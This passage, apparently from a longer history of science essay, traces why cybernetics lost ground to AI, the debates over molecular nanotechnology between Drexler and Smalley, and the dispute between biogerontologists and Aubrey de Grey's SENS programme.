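AI researchers agreed on what counted as a result, usually a program that ran. Cyberneticians had no comparable standard, so it was harder for them to tell whether they were making progress. Critics often fault cybernetics for being vague. Its definitions ranged from a general theory of regulation to the art of constructing defensible metaphors, and Umpleby writes that its members never agreed on fundamentals. But AI was also vague, since its name described a general goal and left plenty of room for different methods.

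Personal quarrels did cybernetics some damage. In the early 1950s Wiener, the movement's most famous member, broke off relations with McCulloch, who chaired its conferences. McCarthy's wish to avoid Wiener also suggests that a famous founder can put off recruits. But the quarrels can't explain why so few students took up cybernetics after Wiener died in 1964.

The loss of military money came too late to have started the decline. AI had overtaken cybernetics in the 1960s, while the Illinois laboratory was still doing well, and the Mansfield Amendment also restricted ARPA. Military money does help explain why AI grew so fast. McCarthy accepted it and kept defending it when students protested, whereas Wiener had publicly refused in 1947 to help with guided missiles. Some other cyberneticians, however, worked happily for the Navy.

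Exaggerated popular claims were a problem for all these fields. In *Giant Brains* (1949), Edmund Berkeley called existing computers thinking machines and told readers how to build one from relays and two light bulbs. Such claims may have made cybernetics look unserious to engineers, and Shannon clearly feared something similar. But Simon's announcement to his students was also immodest, and AI survived many like it.

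Malapi-Nelson argues that the usual explanations neglect tensions within the theory. Von Neumann, for example, found serious limitations in mechanical models of the brain and turned to a more abstract theory of automata. Those limitations may well explain why he lost interest, but they are less likely to have influenced the many engineers and psychologists who used feedback without worrying about the nature of machines.

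The digital computer explains more than any of these. To test a new idea, Ashby had to build or rewire a machine, while a programmer could write another program and run it that afternoon. Researchers could use computers and still study neural networks, which Rochester was already simulating on one. The computer also gave rise to computer science, a new discipline that needed members and subjects, and AI became one of its most prestigious branches. Cyberneticians stayed in their old departments, and universities closed their few teaching programmes when the founders retired. This fits Frickel and Gross's claim that movements succeed where their members can keep meeting potential recruits.

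Success also changed what young researchers thought of the older field. The Open University's *Symbolic AI and Cybernetics*, written by someone who worked in AI in the mid-1980s, recalls colleagues dismissing cybernetics with a shrug as "just empty theory". The writer now considers that view arrogant and quite wrong.

### The networks leave and return

Early AI's largest loss was machine learning with neural networks. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, a network that learns from examples. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. When the output is wrong, a rule adjusts the weights to make the right output more likely next time.

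Minsky had moved from networks to symbols, partly under the influence of Ray Solomonoff, another participant at Dartmouth. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what such networks cannot do. A standard example is that a simple perceptron cannot answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*, because either input alone must produce a "yes". With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* cannot be negative. So *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

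A network with an extra layer of units can do the task easily, but nobody then had a good general method for training one. The Open University says *Perceptrons* halted most research on neural computing for fifteen years. This probably overstates the book's effect, because citation counts reported in Communications of the ACM show that research on networks was most prominent in the 1950s and early 1960s, before the book was published.

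Papert later admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky thought research on neural networks was wasting funds and effort. "Money was at stake," he said. The book's proofs were correct, but Minsky and Papert, like John Tyndall in his lectures in Victorian London, had an interest in which truths they emphasised. Readers took a result about simple networks as a judgement on neural networks in general.

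Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*. This method measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It applies the steersman's feedback loop to thousands of weights at once and, as in steering a ship, corrections that are too large can make the error grow. Control engineers had published closely related calculations in the early 1960s for finding the best flight paths. AI researchers might have found them sooner if they had still been working alongside control engineers.

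They also neglected probability. Only Ray Solomonoff, among those at Dartmouth, concentrated entirely on using probabilities to predict from past examples. Grace Solomonoff recounts that AI researchers later scorned such methods for a while because rule-based systems had become popular.

Turning away from neural networks did limited harm, because computers in the 1960s were far too slow for networks of the size that later proved useful, and there were no large collections of digital images or text to train them on. If researchers had kept working on networks, they might have had good training methods ten or fifteen years earlier, but they would still have had to wait for the hardware. Meanwhile, the field produced tools that all of computing used. McCarthy invented the programming language Lisp and promoted time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

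Networks now dominate AI. The computer scientist Michael Jordan called this an "interesting reversal" in a 2018 essay, part of which appears in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*. Jordan described Wiener's vision as close to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, and McCarthy's as emphasising logic. He wrote that Wiener's agenda had come to prevail "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

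That is right about the methods, though McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt did more for neural networks than Wiener did. The goals owe more to Dartmouth. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines that could use language and form abstractions, and today's networks do both on programmable digital computers. Jordan expected the reversal to be temporary, but it has lasted eight years. Cybernetic ideas, like Gall's ideas about the brain, succeeded without most of the people who had promoted them. The American Society for Cybernetics chose to concentrate on second-order cybernetics only a year after interest in neural networks revived.

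### Automation and purpose

Wiener also asked what automatic machines would do to people. In 1949 he wrote to the president of the United Automobile Workers, warning that automatic factories could put very large numbers of people out of work. According to a 2016 review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, technological unemployment is still a concern, in more complex forms than anyone could have imagined then.

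Wiener's question about purpose came directly from the theory of feedback. A system that corrects its errors will pursue whatever goal people give it, even if they described the goal badly. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories that grants wishes literally. He warned that people needed to be quite sure they had given a machine the purpose they really wanted, because it might act too fast for them to step in.

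Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts and had attended the Dartmouth meeting, replied to Wiener in the same journal. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that its apparent intentions come from its programmer. This does not address Wiener's fear, which was that a machine would follow its instructions exactly.

The Dartmouth group had defined their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine can satisfy that definition while pursuing the wrong goal. AI researchers paid little attention to this possibility, partly because they had left cybernetics and partly because their early programs were too weak to be dangerous. The first chess programs could barely finish a game. Few researchers took up Wiener's question until alignment research began, about four decades after his article.

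## Nanotechnology and the vision of molecular manufacturing

John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics. In nanotechnology, the scientists who separated from the movement kept the name "nanotechnology", and the movement had to find another one.

Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher, coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for machining to within a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). Eric Drexler made it famous in the 1980s by using it for the more ambitious idea of molecular machines that would build products by putting molecules exactly where a designer wanted them.

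### From proteins to nanofactories

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build smaller ones still, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler, then at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, proposed starting from the other end. Living cells are already full of molecular machines. The ribosome, for example, reads genetic instructions and links amino acids into the protein they specify. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that engineers could build on this machinery in three steps:

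1. Design new proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and get bacteria to make them.
2. Assemble the proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points. Cells already contain the kinds of parts this needs, such as motors, bearings and clamps.
3. Use the protein machines to build a second generation out of stiffer materials. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, but the second generation could work in a vacuum, with chemicals too reactive to last in water.

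Molecular manufacturing would use machines to control where a reaction happens. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in solution collide at random, and a chemist who wants to change one bond in a large molecule has to find conditions in which the other bonds don't react. A machine holding the molecule could select the bond by its position alone.

An obvious objection to the first step was that chemists could not predict how natural proteins fold. Drexler replied that engineers have an easier task, because they can choose proteins that fold predictably. A protein 1,000 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. That number does not help anyone find a good sequence, but Drexler was right about the principle. By 1988 chemists had designed a small protein that was much more stable than natural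 ones of similar size, though they still could not predict natural folds.

The third step was more speculative, and Drexler argued for it by analogy with existing machines rather than by designing a new one. One objection was that organisms would already use such machinery if it were possible and useful. Drexler answered that the same reasoning would rule out the wheel. This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't show that the machinery is possible.

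In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for the general public, Drexler described molecular machines he called *assemblers*. Some would be able to copy themselves, which would let them make almost anything cheaply. He expected them to cure disease, make ageing optional and open up the solar system. He also warned that runaway copies could threaten life on Earth, a danger that came to be called "grey goo".

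Drexler gave the technical case for molecular manufacturing in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis. According to the Foresight Institute, further analysis showed that swarms of microscopic assemblers were far from the most efficient design. He later proposed a *nanofactory*, a desktop machine about the size of a microwave oven. Inside it, tiny devices would carry out *mechanosynthesis*, chemical reactions guided by mechanical positioning, and larger devices would join the resulting parts into products.

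One of Drexler's illustrations shows how a tool might add carbon to a workpiece. The tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a double bond on the workpiece, then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds that still hold the carbon to the tool. It then pulls away, which breaks the other bond and leaves the carbon behind.

Small machines can also work faster. An arm one metre long that moves at one metre per second can make roughly one stroke per second, while an arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can make a million. Relative to its weight, a nanofactory could therefore make products about a million times as fast as an ordinary factory, provided that nearly every stroke worked as intended.

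### The enthusiasts and the laboratory scientists

Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare society for these technologies. The institute shared many interests with transhumanists. Drexler and his ally Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, both held positions at Alcor, a cryonics organisation whose customers hoped that molecular machines would one day repair their frozen bodies. Foresight started a blog in 2000 and used the first post to announce a paper called "Coding a Transhuman AI".

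About 150 people attended Foresight's first conference in 1989, and more than half of the talks were about policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas. The November 1998 conference drew about 300 people, more than 120 of them from university or government laboratories, and its main speaker was a Nobel laureate. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), Drexler nevertheless attacked his critics from the podium and complained that nobody was doing serious research into nanotechnology. He joked that he had never been refused a federal grant because he had never applied for one.

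Most of the scientists in the audience had come to hear about one another's experiments. Many of Drexler's keenest followers were computer scientists, and Merkle said they were comfortable with the idea of assemblers because "you can do it on a computer". George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, thought enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists learned more about making things at this scale. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had attended two earlier conferences, said Drexler was "now almost a bystander".

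Laboratory work on the nanoscale also had its own origins. At IBM in Zurich, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented the *scanning tunnelling microscope*, which moves a very sharp tip across a surface and can detect single atoms. They won a Nobel Prize in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* was published. Other IBM researchers later used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms, and Japanese scientists discovered carbon nanotubes in 1991.

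None of these discoveries depended on Drexler. But Smalley, who became the movement's best-known critic, told Drexler in 2003 that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology".

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

Drexler addressed policymakers in Washington before most of the laboratory scientists did. In June 1992 he told a Senate hearing chaired by Al Gore that building things molecule by molecule could be cleaner and more efficient than any existing form of manufacturing. The historian W. Patrick McCray describes what happened next in *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005).

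Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation, wanted a large research programme without the exaggerated claims. In March 1999 he proposed one to the White House that would cost about $500 million a year. Its supporters argued that Japan and Europe were ahead, which after the Cold War worried politicians more than Soviet weapons did. Smalley said the money would support individual researchers and small teams, not one or two giant laboratories. In January 2000, at Caltech, where Feynman had worked, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

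Defining the field by size suited a broad coalition, because a chemist who made catalysts could now apply for nanotechnology money without an interest in molecular machines. The initiative coordinated federal agencies, each of which funded research for its own mission, according to the National Academies. It awarded no grants itself. This arrangement was a poor fit for Drexler's programme, which he described as one large engineering project whose parts had to work together.

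| Fiscal year | US federal funding for nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $115 million |
| 2001 | $465 million |
| 2005 | about $1.1 billion |
| 2007 | $1.277 billion (requested) |

Agencies planned to spend $1,054 million in 2006, about two-thirds of it on basic research, materials, and devices. They planned to spend $47 million on nanomanufacturing of every kind, less than the $82 million for studying social issues and related work. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* includes McCray's later estimate that total spending would be close to $25 billion by the time President Obama left office in 2017.

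McCray regards the scientists' efforts to separate their research from Drexler's visions as a classic example of boundary-work. But the scientists and their political allies also borrowed from those visions. In 1998 Neal Lane, Clinton's science adviser, told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces directly to Drexler. By 2005 the main commercial products were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics. The field kept a very ambitious public goal but spent most of its money on more modest ones.

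Drexler's warnings were harder for the initiative's supporters to use. In an April 2000 *Wired* article, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called self-copying assemblers a threat to humanity and urged a halt to research. McCray found no direct evidence that the article affected the debate in Congress that summer, but it gave supporters a reason to show that assemblers were impossible.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

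In September 2001, Smalley argued in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* that molecular assemblers could not work. When an assembler adds an atom to a structure, he wrote, it disturbs the bonds between all the atoms nearby, so it would have to control each of them with a separate manipulator arm. But the region is only about a nanometre across, and the arms' fingers are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't room for them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often stick to the finger holding it and could not be released in the right place.

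Transhumanists followed the dispute closely. Hal Finney posted long extracts from Smalley's article to a transhumanist mailing list and said that people who knew Smalley's criticisms would find nothing new.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange. Drexler wrote that his machines, like enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) and ribosomes, neither had nor needed such fingers. They work by holding whole molecules in the right positions. The atoms inside each molecule stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

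The ribosome is a counterexample to the fat-fingers argument as Smalley first made it, since it builds proteins precisely without an arm for every atom. Drexler had written about positioning reactive molecules since 1981, though the popular phrase "atom by atom" wrongly suggested that he meant handling each atom separately.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work in water, and that living things have never made a crystal of silicon, steel, or most of the other materials in modern technology. He argued that assemblers could not build a laser or a radio if they needed water, and that working without it would require a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

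Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its machines would bring molecules together in a fixed position, and neighbouring chemical groups could have the same effects as a solvent. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or make something else.

Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but not the one you want, and that the number of reactions that would work reliably was probably "a very, very short list". He then told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children," and described essays he had read by Houston schoolchildren, many of whom were frightened of self-copying robots.

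Drexler followed the steps he set out in 1981, in which proteins come first and machines that need no water come later, though he may seem to have changed his argument by relying on enzymes and then doing without them. The letters did not settle how many reactions a machine could carry out reliably on dry surfaces, or whether those reactions would be enough to build another such machine. Drexler had calculations and Smalley had a chemist's experience, but there were very few relevant experiments. In 2000, one group had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, an encouraging result but still far from molecular manufacturing.

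### The study that Congress dropped

A government review might have helped. On 7 May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 405 to 19 for a bill to put the nanotechnology programme into law. The bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing to identify the main scientific and technical barriers, estimate how long the work might take, and recommend a research agenda.

President Bush signed the final Act on 3 December, two days after the Drexler–Smalley letters appeared. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years, but the study it required covered only "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, parts drift together and stick because they fit, as the proteins of a ribosome can in a test tube. Scientists already knew this was possible, so the new wording removed the question Drexler's supporters wanted answered.

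The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies, had lobbied for the change. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that wanted the study reinstated, an Alliance official told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked bloggers who believed in a "devious cabal". He said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

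The lobbying may not have decided the matter, because the House and Senate had written different bills and negotiators had to make some changes anyway. The AIP reported that the House version authorised studies of manufacturing and safety, while the Senate's set up two research centres. But the Alliance clearly wanted the study removed, and its members had a financial interest in avoiding association with Drexler.

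### What the National Research Council recommended

The National Research Council, which carried out the study, chose to answer the larger question as well. Its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), therefore gave Drexler's supporters a short version of the review they had lost.

The committee concluded that self-assembly works for materials and simple devices but not for very complex objects, because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each part has a chance *p* of going in wrongly, the chance that an object with *N* parts has no errors is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With one error per 1,000 parts, an object of 100 parts has no errors about 90% of the time, but an object of 10,000 parts has none only about once in 22,000 attempts. Building complex objects from molecules therefore requires some form of control or error correction, and Drexler's machines were one proposal for providing it.

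The committee found that his technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but noted that the tools he needed did not exist and that modeling a structure as stable on a computer does not show how to build it. It thought nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such machines could perform, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It compared the work both to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 publication on spaceflight, which turned out to be right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

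The review recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. Drexler summarised it as saying that research in this direction deserved support. That is fair but incomplete, because the committee recommended experiments that might or might not work, not his whole programme.

About fifty years after Feynman's talk, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the experiments recommended in 2006. The physicist Richard Jones replied in the comments that scientists had done a lot of work on chemical reactions with scanning tunnelling microscopes, and that the federal nanotechnology initiative had no doubt paid for some of it. Both could be right, because a physicist can study such reactions without trying to build a nanofactory. Jones added that the technique had so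 far proved harder and less useful than people had expected.

### Was it a takeover?

Drexler's supporters describe what happened as a theft. In their account, he made the word "nanotechnology" famous, Congress voted for billions because of what he had promised, and chemists and materials scientists then took the money and shut him out. *The nanotechnology we were promised*, an essay on the Foresight Institute's site, says that funders "actively excluded" molecular manufacturing, and that a tenth of one percent of the initiative's budget would have paid for a thorough feasibility study. The budget was about $1 billion a year, so that share would have been about $1 million.

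The history of the dropped study supports part of this, as do House speeches from November 2003, in which one congressman spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

But Jones thinks the takeover story is "hugely misleading at almost every point". He argues that Feynman's talk was a loose collection of ideas, some of which mainstream engineers had already used to make computer chips and lasers. He also thinks the story gives Drexler too little credit for originality, because Drexler drew so much on biology. Jones's scientific objection is that molecular machines in water work on different principles from ordinary machinery, so a cell's motors are a poor guide to tiny gears and conveyor belts. He estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was in the United States, and wrote that the quarrel wasn't relevant elsewhere.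 If scientists in China, Korea and Japan also worked mostly on things other than molecular manufacturing, American lobbyists can't be the whole explanation.

Critics also questioned whether a lack of money was the problem. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* pointed out that Merkle and his colleague Robert Freitas had kept publishing huge volumes of theory after 2006, while Philip Moriarty, a physicist in Britain, had found funding for experiments. It also asked why supporters of these ideas could raise money for Singularity University, which taught about the possible results, but not for laboratory work. Being unable to afford a laboratory could explain the focus on theory, but Drexler's joke about never having applied for a grant weakens the claim that agencies had turned him away.

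The movement also had no agreed plan, as the Foresight essay admits. The essay suggests returning to Feynman's approach of making machines smaller in stages. In 1960 an engineer won a prize from Feynman for a motor 195 micrometres in radius, and *Nanosystems* describes one of 195 nanometres, a thousand times smaller. Five reductions by a factor of four, at four years each, would cover the difference in twenty years. The essay does not explain how anyone would carry out the later reductions, and its route is completely different from the protein design that Drexler had proposed in 1981.

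Nanoscience would probably have grown without Drexler, though more slowly and under another name. His programme might have made little progress even with a fair hearing, but the people who benefited from his publicity helped deny him one. His supporters now call their goal "molecular manufacturing" or "atomically precise manufacturing", because people no longer understand "nanotechnology" to mean that.

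The rocket societies kept much of their original ambition because armies wanted the same large rockets. Nanotechnology's funders, however, wanted better coatings, sensors and computer chips, which researchers could deliver without building the molecule-positioning machine that Drexler's movement had envisioned.

### Atomically precise fabrication in 2026

The boundary has since softened somewhat. By 2016 the US Department of Energy's Advanced Manufacturing Office was promoting atomically precise manufacturing. Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 paper, is now ordinary science, and *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) notes that researchers use AI for it. Researchers can also fold DNA into chosen shapes. *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (AZoNano, September 2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has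 developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials.

The work closest to mechanosynthesis comes from a private company in Ottawa, CBN Nano Technologies. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope uses its tip as the tool and the surface as the workpiece, but the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is hard to determine. The company swapped the two, putting specially designed tool molecules on the surface and the silicon workpiece on the probe. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the method and has sixty authors, including Merkle and Freitas.

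In May 2026, members of the team reported using inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy to place two-carbon units at chosen sites on silicon (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Positioning the reactants drove the reaction, without heat, light or an electric current. A month later, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, the company reported using different molecular tools to add carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms, and making a variety of previously undescribed structures.

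In his exchange with Drexler, Smalley had doubted that anyone could do complex chemistry "with only dry surfaces and a vacuum". Several reactions are now known to work under those conditions, and none needs an enzyme. The size of the Ottawa team also supports the view that such experiments required more money and coordination than one professor's grant could provide, although the team had the benefit of twenty years of improvements in instruments and computers.

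It has not shown that the list is long enough to build a machine. Cowie and colleagues write that to build upwards from the surface, researchers must place fragments reliably and then carry out further reactions on what they have built. As of December 2026, nobody has built a nanofactory, which would have to do this many billions of times with hardly any mistakes.

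## Longevity science and transhumanism

Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to make ageing optional, and many transhumanists shared that hope. *Biogerontology*, the study of the biology of ageing, began independently of their movement. It had a learned society, a journal and a US government institute before transhumanists had much of an organisation. Biogerontologists spent those decades trying to dissociate themselves from people who sold cures for old age, and most later kept their distance from transhumanists as well.

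### A field with a bad name

*From Elixirs to Geroscience* traces anti-ageing back to Taoist elixirs and the soma of Vedic tradition. Eminent scientists also made such promises. In 1889 the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, then 72, told colleagues in Paris that injections of extracts from animal testicles had made him stronger, and others were soon selling similar products. Biologists who proposed to slow ageing in the mid-twentieth century were therefore awkwardly associated with these earlier claims.

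In *Anti-aging science* (2008), Jennifer Fishman, Robert Binstock and Marcie Lambrix used archives to trace how American biogerontologists overcame their field's poor reputation. Other scientists had linked the field with charlatans, regarded the control of ageing as a forbidden subject, and thought the research poor. Fishman and her colleagues credit the field's recovery to the National Institute on Aging (NIA), progress in genetics, and persistent boundary-work to distinguish the research from illegitimate science.

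The NIA owed its existence to a campaign, though not one for immortality. According to the Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, the medical research lobbyist Florence Mahoney fought for the institute almost single-handedly. President Nixon vetoed a first bill in 1972. Supporters persisted, and a bill creating the institute became law on 31 May 1974, as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Establishing a National Institute on Aging* records. Kelley, Addie and colleagues (2024), in *NIA's 50th Anniversary*, recall that the idea of studying ageing met much scepticism at the time.

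The National Institute on Aging (NIA) funded biogerontologists, but not generously. Its *NIA Timeline* dates the institute's first Alzheimer's disease centres to 1984, and Congress probably found it easier to support research on a named disease than on ageing in general. By 2005 the NIA received about 3% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health and spent only a tenth of that on the basic biology of ageing.

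Ageing research was slow to attract scientists. When Leonard Guarente of MIT told his bosses in 1991 that he wanted to study ageing in baker's yeast, many thought he was devoting his career to a lost cause. He told Reporting Texas (2010) that the subject had a "checkered" history. Genetics helped to change this, because other laboratories can check whether a mutation lengthens an animal's life. In the late 1990s the geneticist Joshua Lederberg also persuaded Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, to pay for a foundation that supported biologists who wanted to work on ageing.

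proto.life's *The Buck Institute* (2022) says that the modern field "officially began" in 1988, when scientists in Colorado identified a gene whose mutation lengthened the life of a tiny worm. That would make the field 14 years younger than its own government institute. The worm is a good place to begin the story if one would rather not mention Brown-Séquard.

By the early 2000s biogerontologists had a scientific reputation to protect. In 2002, 51 scientists signed a statement that no product on the market had been proved to slow human ageing. Binstock (2003), in *The War on "Anti-Aging Medicine"*, interpreted such attacks largely as boundary-work, a way for established researchers to protect their legitimacy and funding. The hormones and supplements could still be worthless even if the scientists gained by denouncing them.

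The two sides differed more over evidence and commerce than over the goal, and some respected biogerontologists had ambitious hopes independently of transhumanists. *Anti-aging medicine and research* (2004) points out that many of the biogerontologists who attacked anti-ageing medicine were themselves trying to slow or arrest ageing. UNC Bioethics' *Boundaries and Labels* describes their hope as adding "decades or more of healthy and active years". In *Extending Life*, Miller argued that if drugs could slow human ageing as much as scientists could already slow it in rodents, people would gain more healthy years than from abolishing cancer, cardiovascular disease and adult-onset diabetes. Miller thought such a treatment might raise the average age at death to about 112.

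### De Grey's repair programme

Aubrey de Grey wanted people to live beyond 112 years. According to *Do You Want to Live Forever*, a 2005 profile in MIT Technology Review, he was a computer scientist at Cambridge who had taught himself biology and had never done a laboratory experiment in it. He called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). "Negligible senescence" means that a person's risk of death no longer rises noticeably with age.

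De Grey reasoned that the body's ordinary chemistry continually causes small amounts of damage, which does little harm until a lot of it has built up. Most biogerontologists hoped to slow the build-up by changing that chemistry. De Grey thought this risky, because the chemistry is complicated and keeps us alive. He proposed to leave it alone and remove the damage from time to time. MIT Technology Review's *Undoing Aging with Molecular and Cellular Damage Repair* gives the example of vintage cars, which never stop wearing but last indefinitely because their owners keep repairing them.

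The first version of SENS, in 2002, had nine categories of damage. De Grey later folded two of them, the ageing of the hormone and immune systems, into the other seven.

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body does not replace them | Add stem cells, or stimulate the remaining cells to divide |
| Senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, linger and harm their neighbours | Kill them selectively |
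| Mutations in the cell nucleus lead to cancer | Delete the genes that let tumours grow without limit |
| Mutations build up in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Put backup copies of the affected genes in the nucleus |
| Waste builds up inside cells | Supply enzymes that can digest it |
| Waste builds up between cells | Stimulate the immune system to clear it |
| Chemical links between proteins stiffen the arteries and other tissues | Break the links with drugs |

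De Grey's cancer proposal shows the scale of his plans. Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten each time a cell divides, until the cell can no longer divide. Most tumours avoid this by making telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. De Grey proposed deleting the telomerase genes from the whole body. But the stem cells that renew the blood, skin and gut also need telomerase, so doctors would have to replace those cells about once a decade for the rest of the patient's life.

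De Grey thought the first treatments could be imperfect. If one gave a 60-year-old an extra 20 years, researchers would have those 20 years to improve it before she needed it again. If progress added more than a year to her remaining life expectancy every year, she would never die of ageing. De Grey called this *longevity escape velocity*. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the improvements arriving in time, and the damage that the first treatments leave behind may well be the hardest to repair.

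In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey used the idea to accuse other scientists of false modesty. The biologist David Sinclair had assured the bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposed life extension, that medicine could lengthen human life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. De Grey sided with Kass, arguing that if a modest extension worked, people would want more and scientists would try to provide it.

This made him popular with transhumanists. In 2002 he spoke alongside Ralph Merkle, Drexler's ally, at a conference on "extreme life extension" held by the cryonics company Alcor. He told the BBC in 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. MIT Technology Review (2022) calls him "a secular guru" and reports that he greatly irritated most scientists who studied ageing. He co-founded two charities, the Methuselah Foundation and the SENS Research Foundation, which paid for laboratory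 work.

But Bruce Ames and Judith Campisi, both well-known laboratory biologists, co-authored the 2002 SENS paper, so transhumanists did not simply bring SENS in from outside.

### Warner's 28 and the engineer's reply

In November 2005 Huber Warner, who had run the NIA's programme on the biology of ageing, and 27 other biogerontologists rejected SENS in the journal *EMBO Reports*. They wrote that it was "so far from plausible that it commands no respect at all" among informed scientists, as quoted by senescence.info, a reference site on ageing. Their main objection was that none of the proposed repairs had ever lengthened any organism's life.

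Critics also argued that de Grey needed every repair to succeed, when most new treatments fail. senescence.info gives a success rate of about 20% for drugs in clinical trials. If each of seven repairs had one attempt and a 20% chance, the chance that all seven worked would be 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. This assumes that researchers give up after one failure. With ten independent attempts at each repair, the chance of at least one success per repair is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the chance of getting all seven is about 45%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many attempts anyone could fund. The 20% figure also favors de Grey's case, since it applies to drugs that have already reached human trials, and most of his repairs were nowhere near that stage.

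De Grey replied in the same issue, in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology* (2005). He wrote that engineering differs profoundly from science in its goals, methods and skills. Henry Ford, he argued, did not warn his customers that the separate parts of a car don't move when someone pours burning petrol on them. De Grey thought it equally pointless to ask whether one repair alone would lengthen life, since the other kinds of damage would still kill the animal.

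De Grey also said that his critics had missed published evidence. They had said they would be impressed by evidence that a certain drug could reverse some aspects of ageing by breaking the links between proteins. He pointed out that other researchers had already published such evidence, and that the drug had reached clinical trials. None of the 28 signatories had attended his recent conference, but many equally eminent people who had declined to sign had. He suggested that those who declined might know something the signatories did not. That is possible, but scientists who already liked SENS were also more likely to go to a SENS conference.

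The car analogy is partly right, because a part can be essential without doing anything useful alone. Warner's complaint therefore does not prove that the whole programme would fail. However, Ford's customers could see a complete car running, and nobody had a complete set of repairs for a mouse. Engineers also test whether each part does its own job. On that test SENS was uneven, with one drug in trials while no one had any idea how to replace all of a person's stem cells every ten years. Even the drug is now a discouraging example, because its developer ran short of money and stopped the trials in 2009.

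The exchange was partly about money and reputation. De Grey thought that biogerontologists had trouble impressing politicians because their rhetoric was naive. Warner's group may have feared that de Grey's talk of living to 1,000 would do more damage by reviving the bad reputation that the field had taken thirty years to lose.

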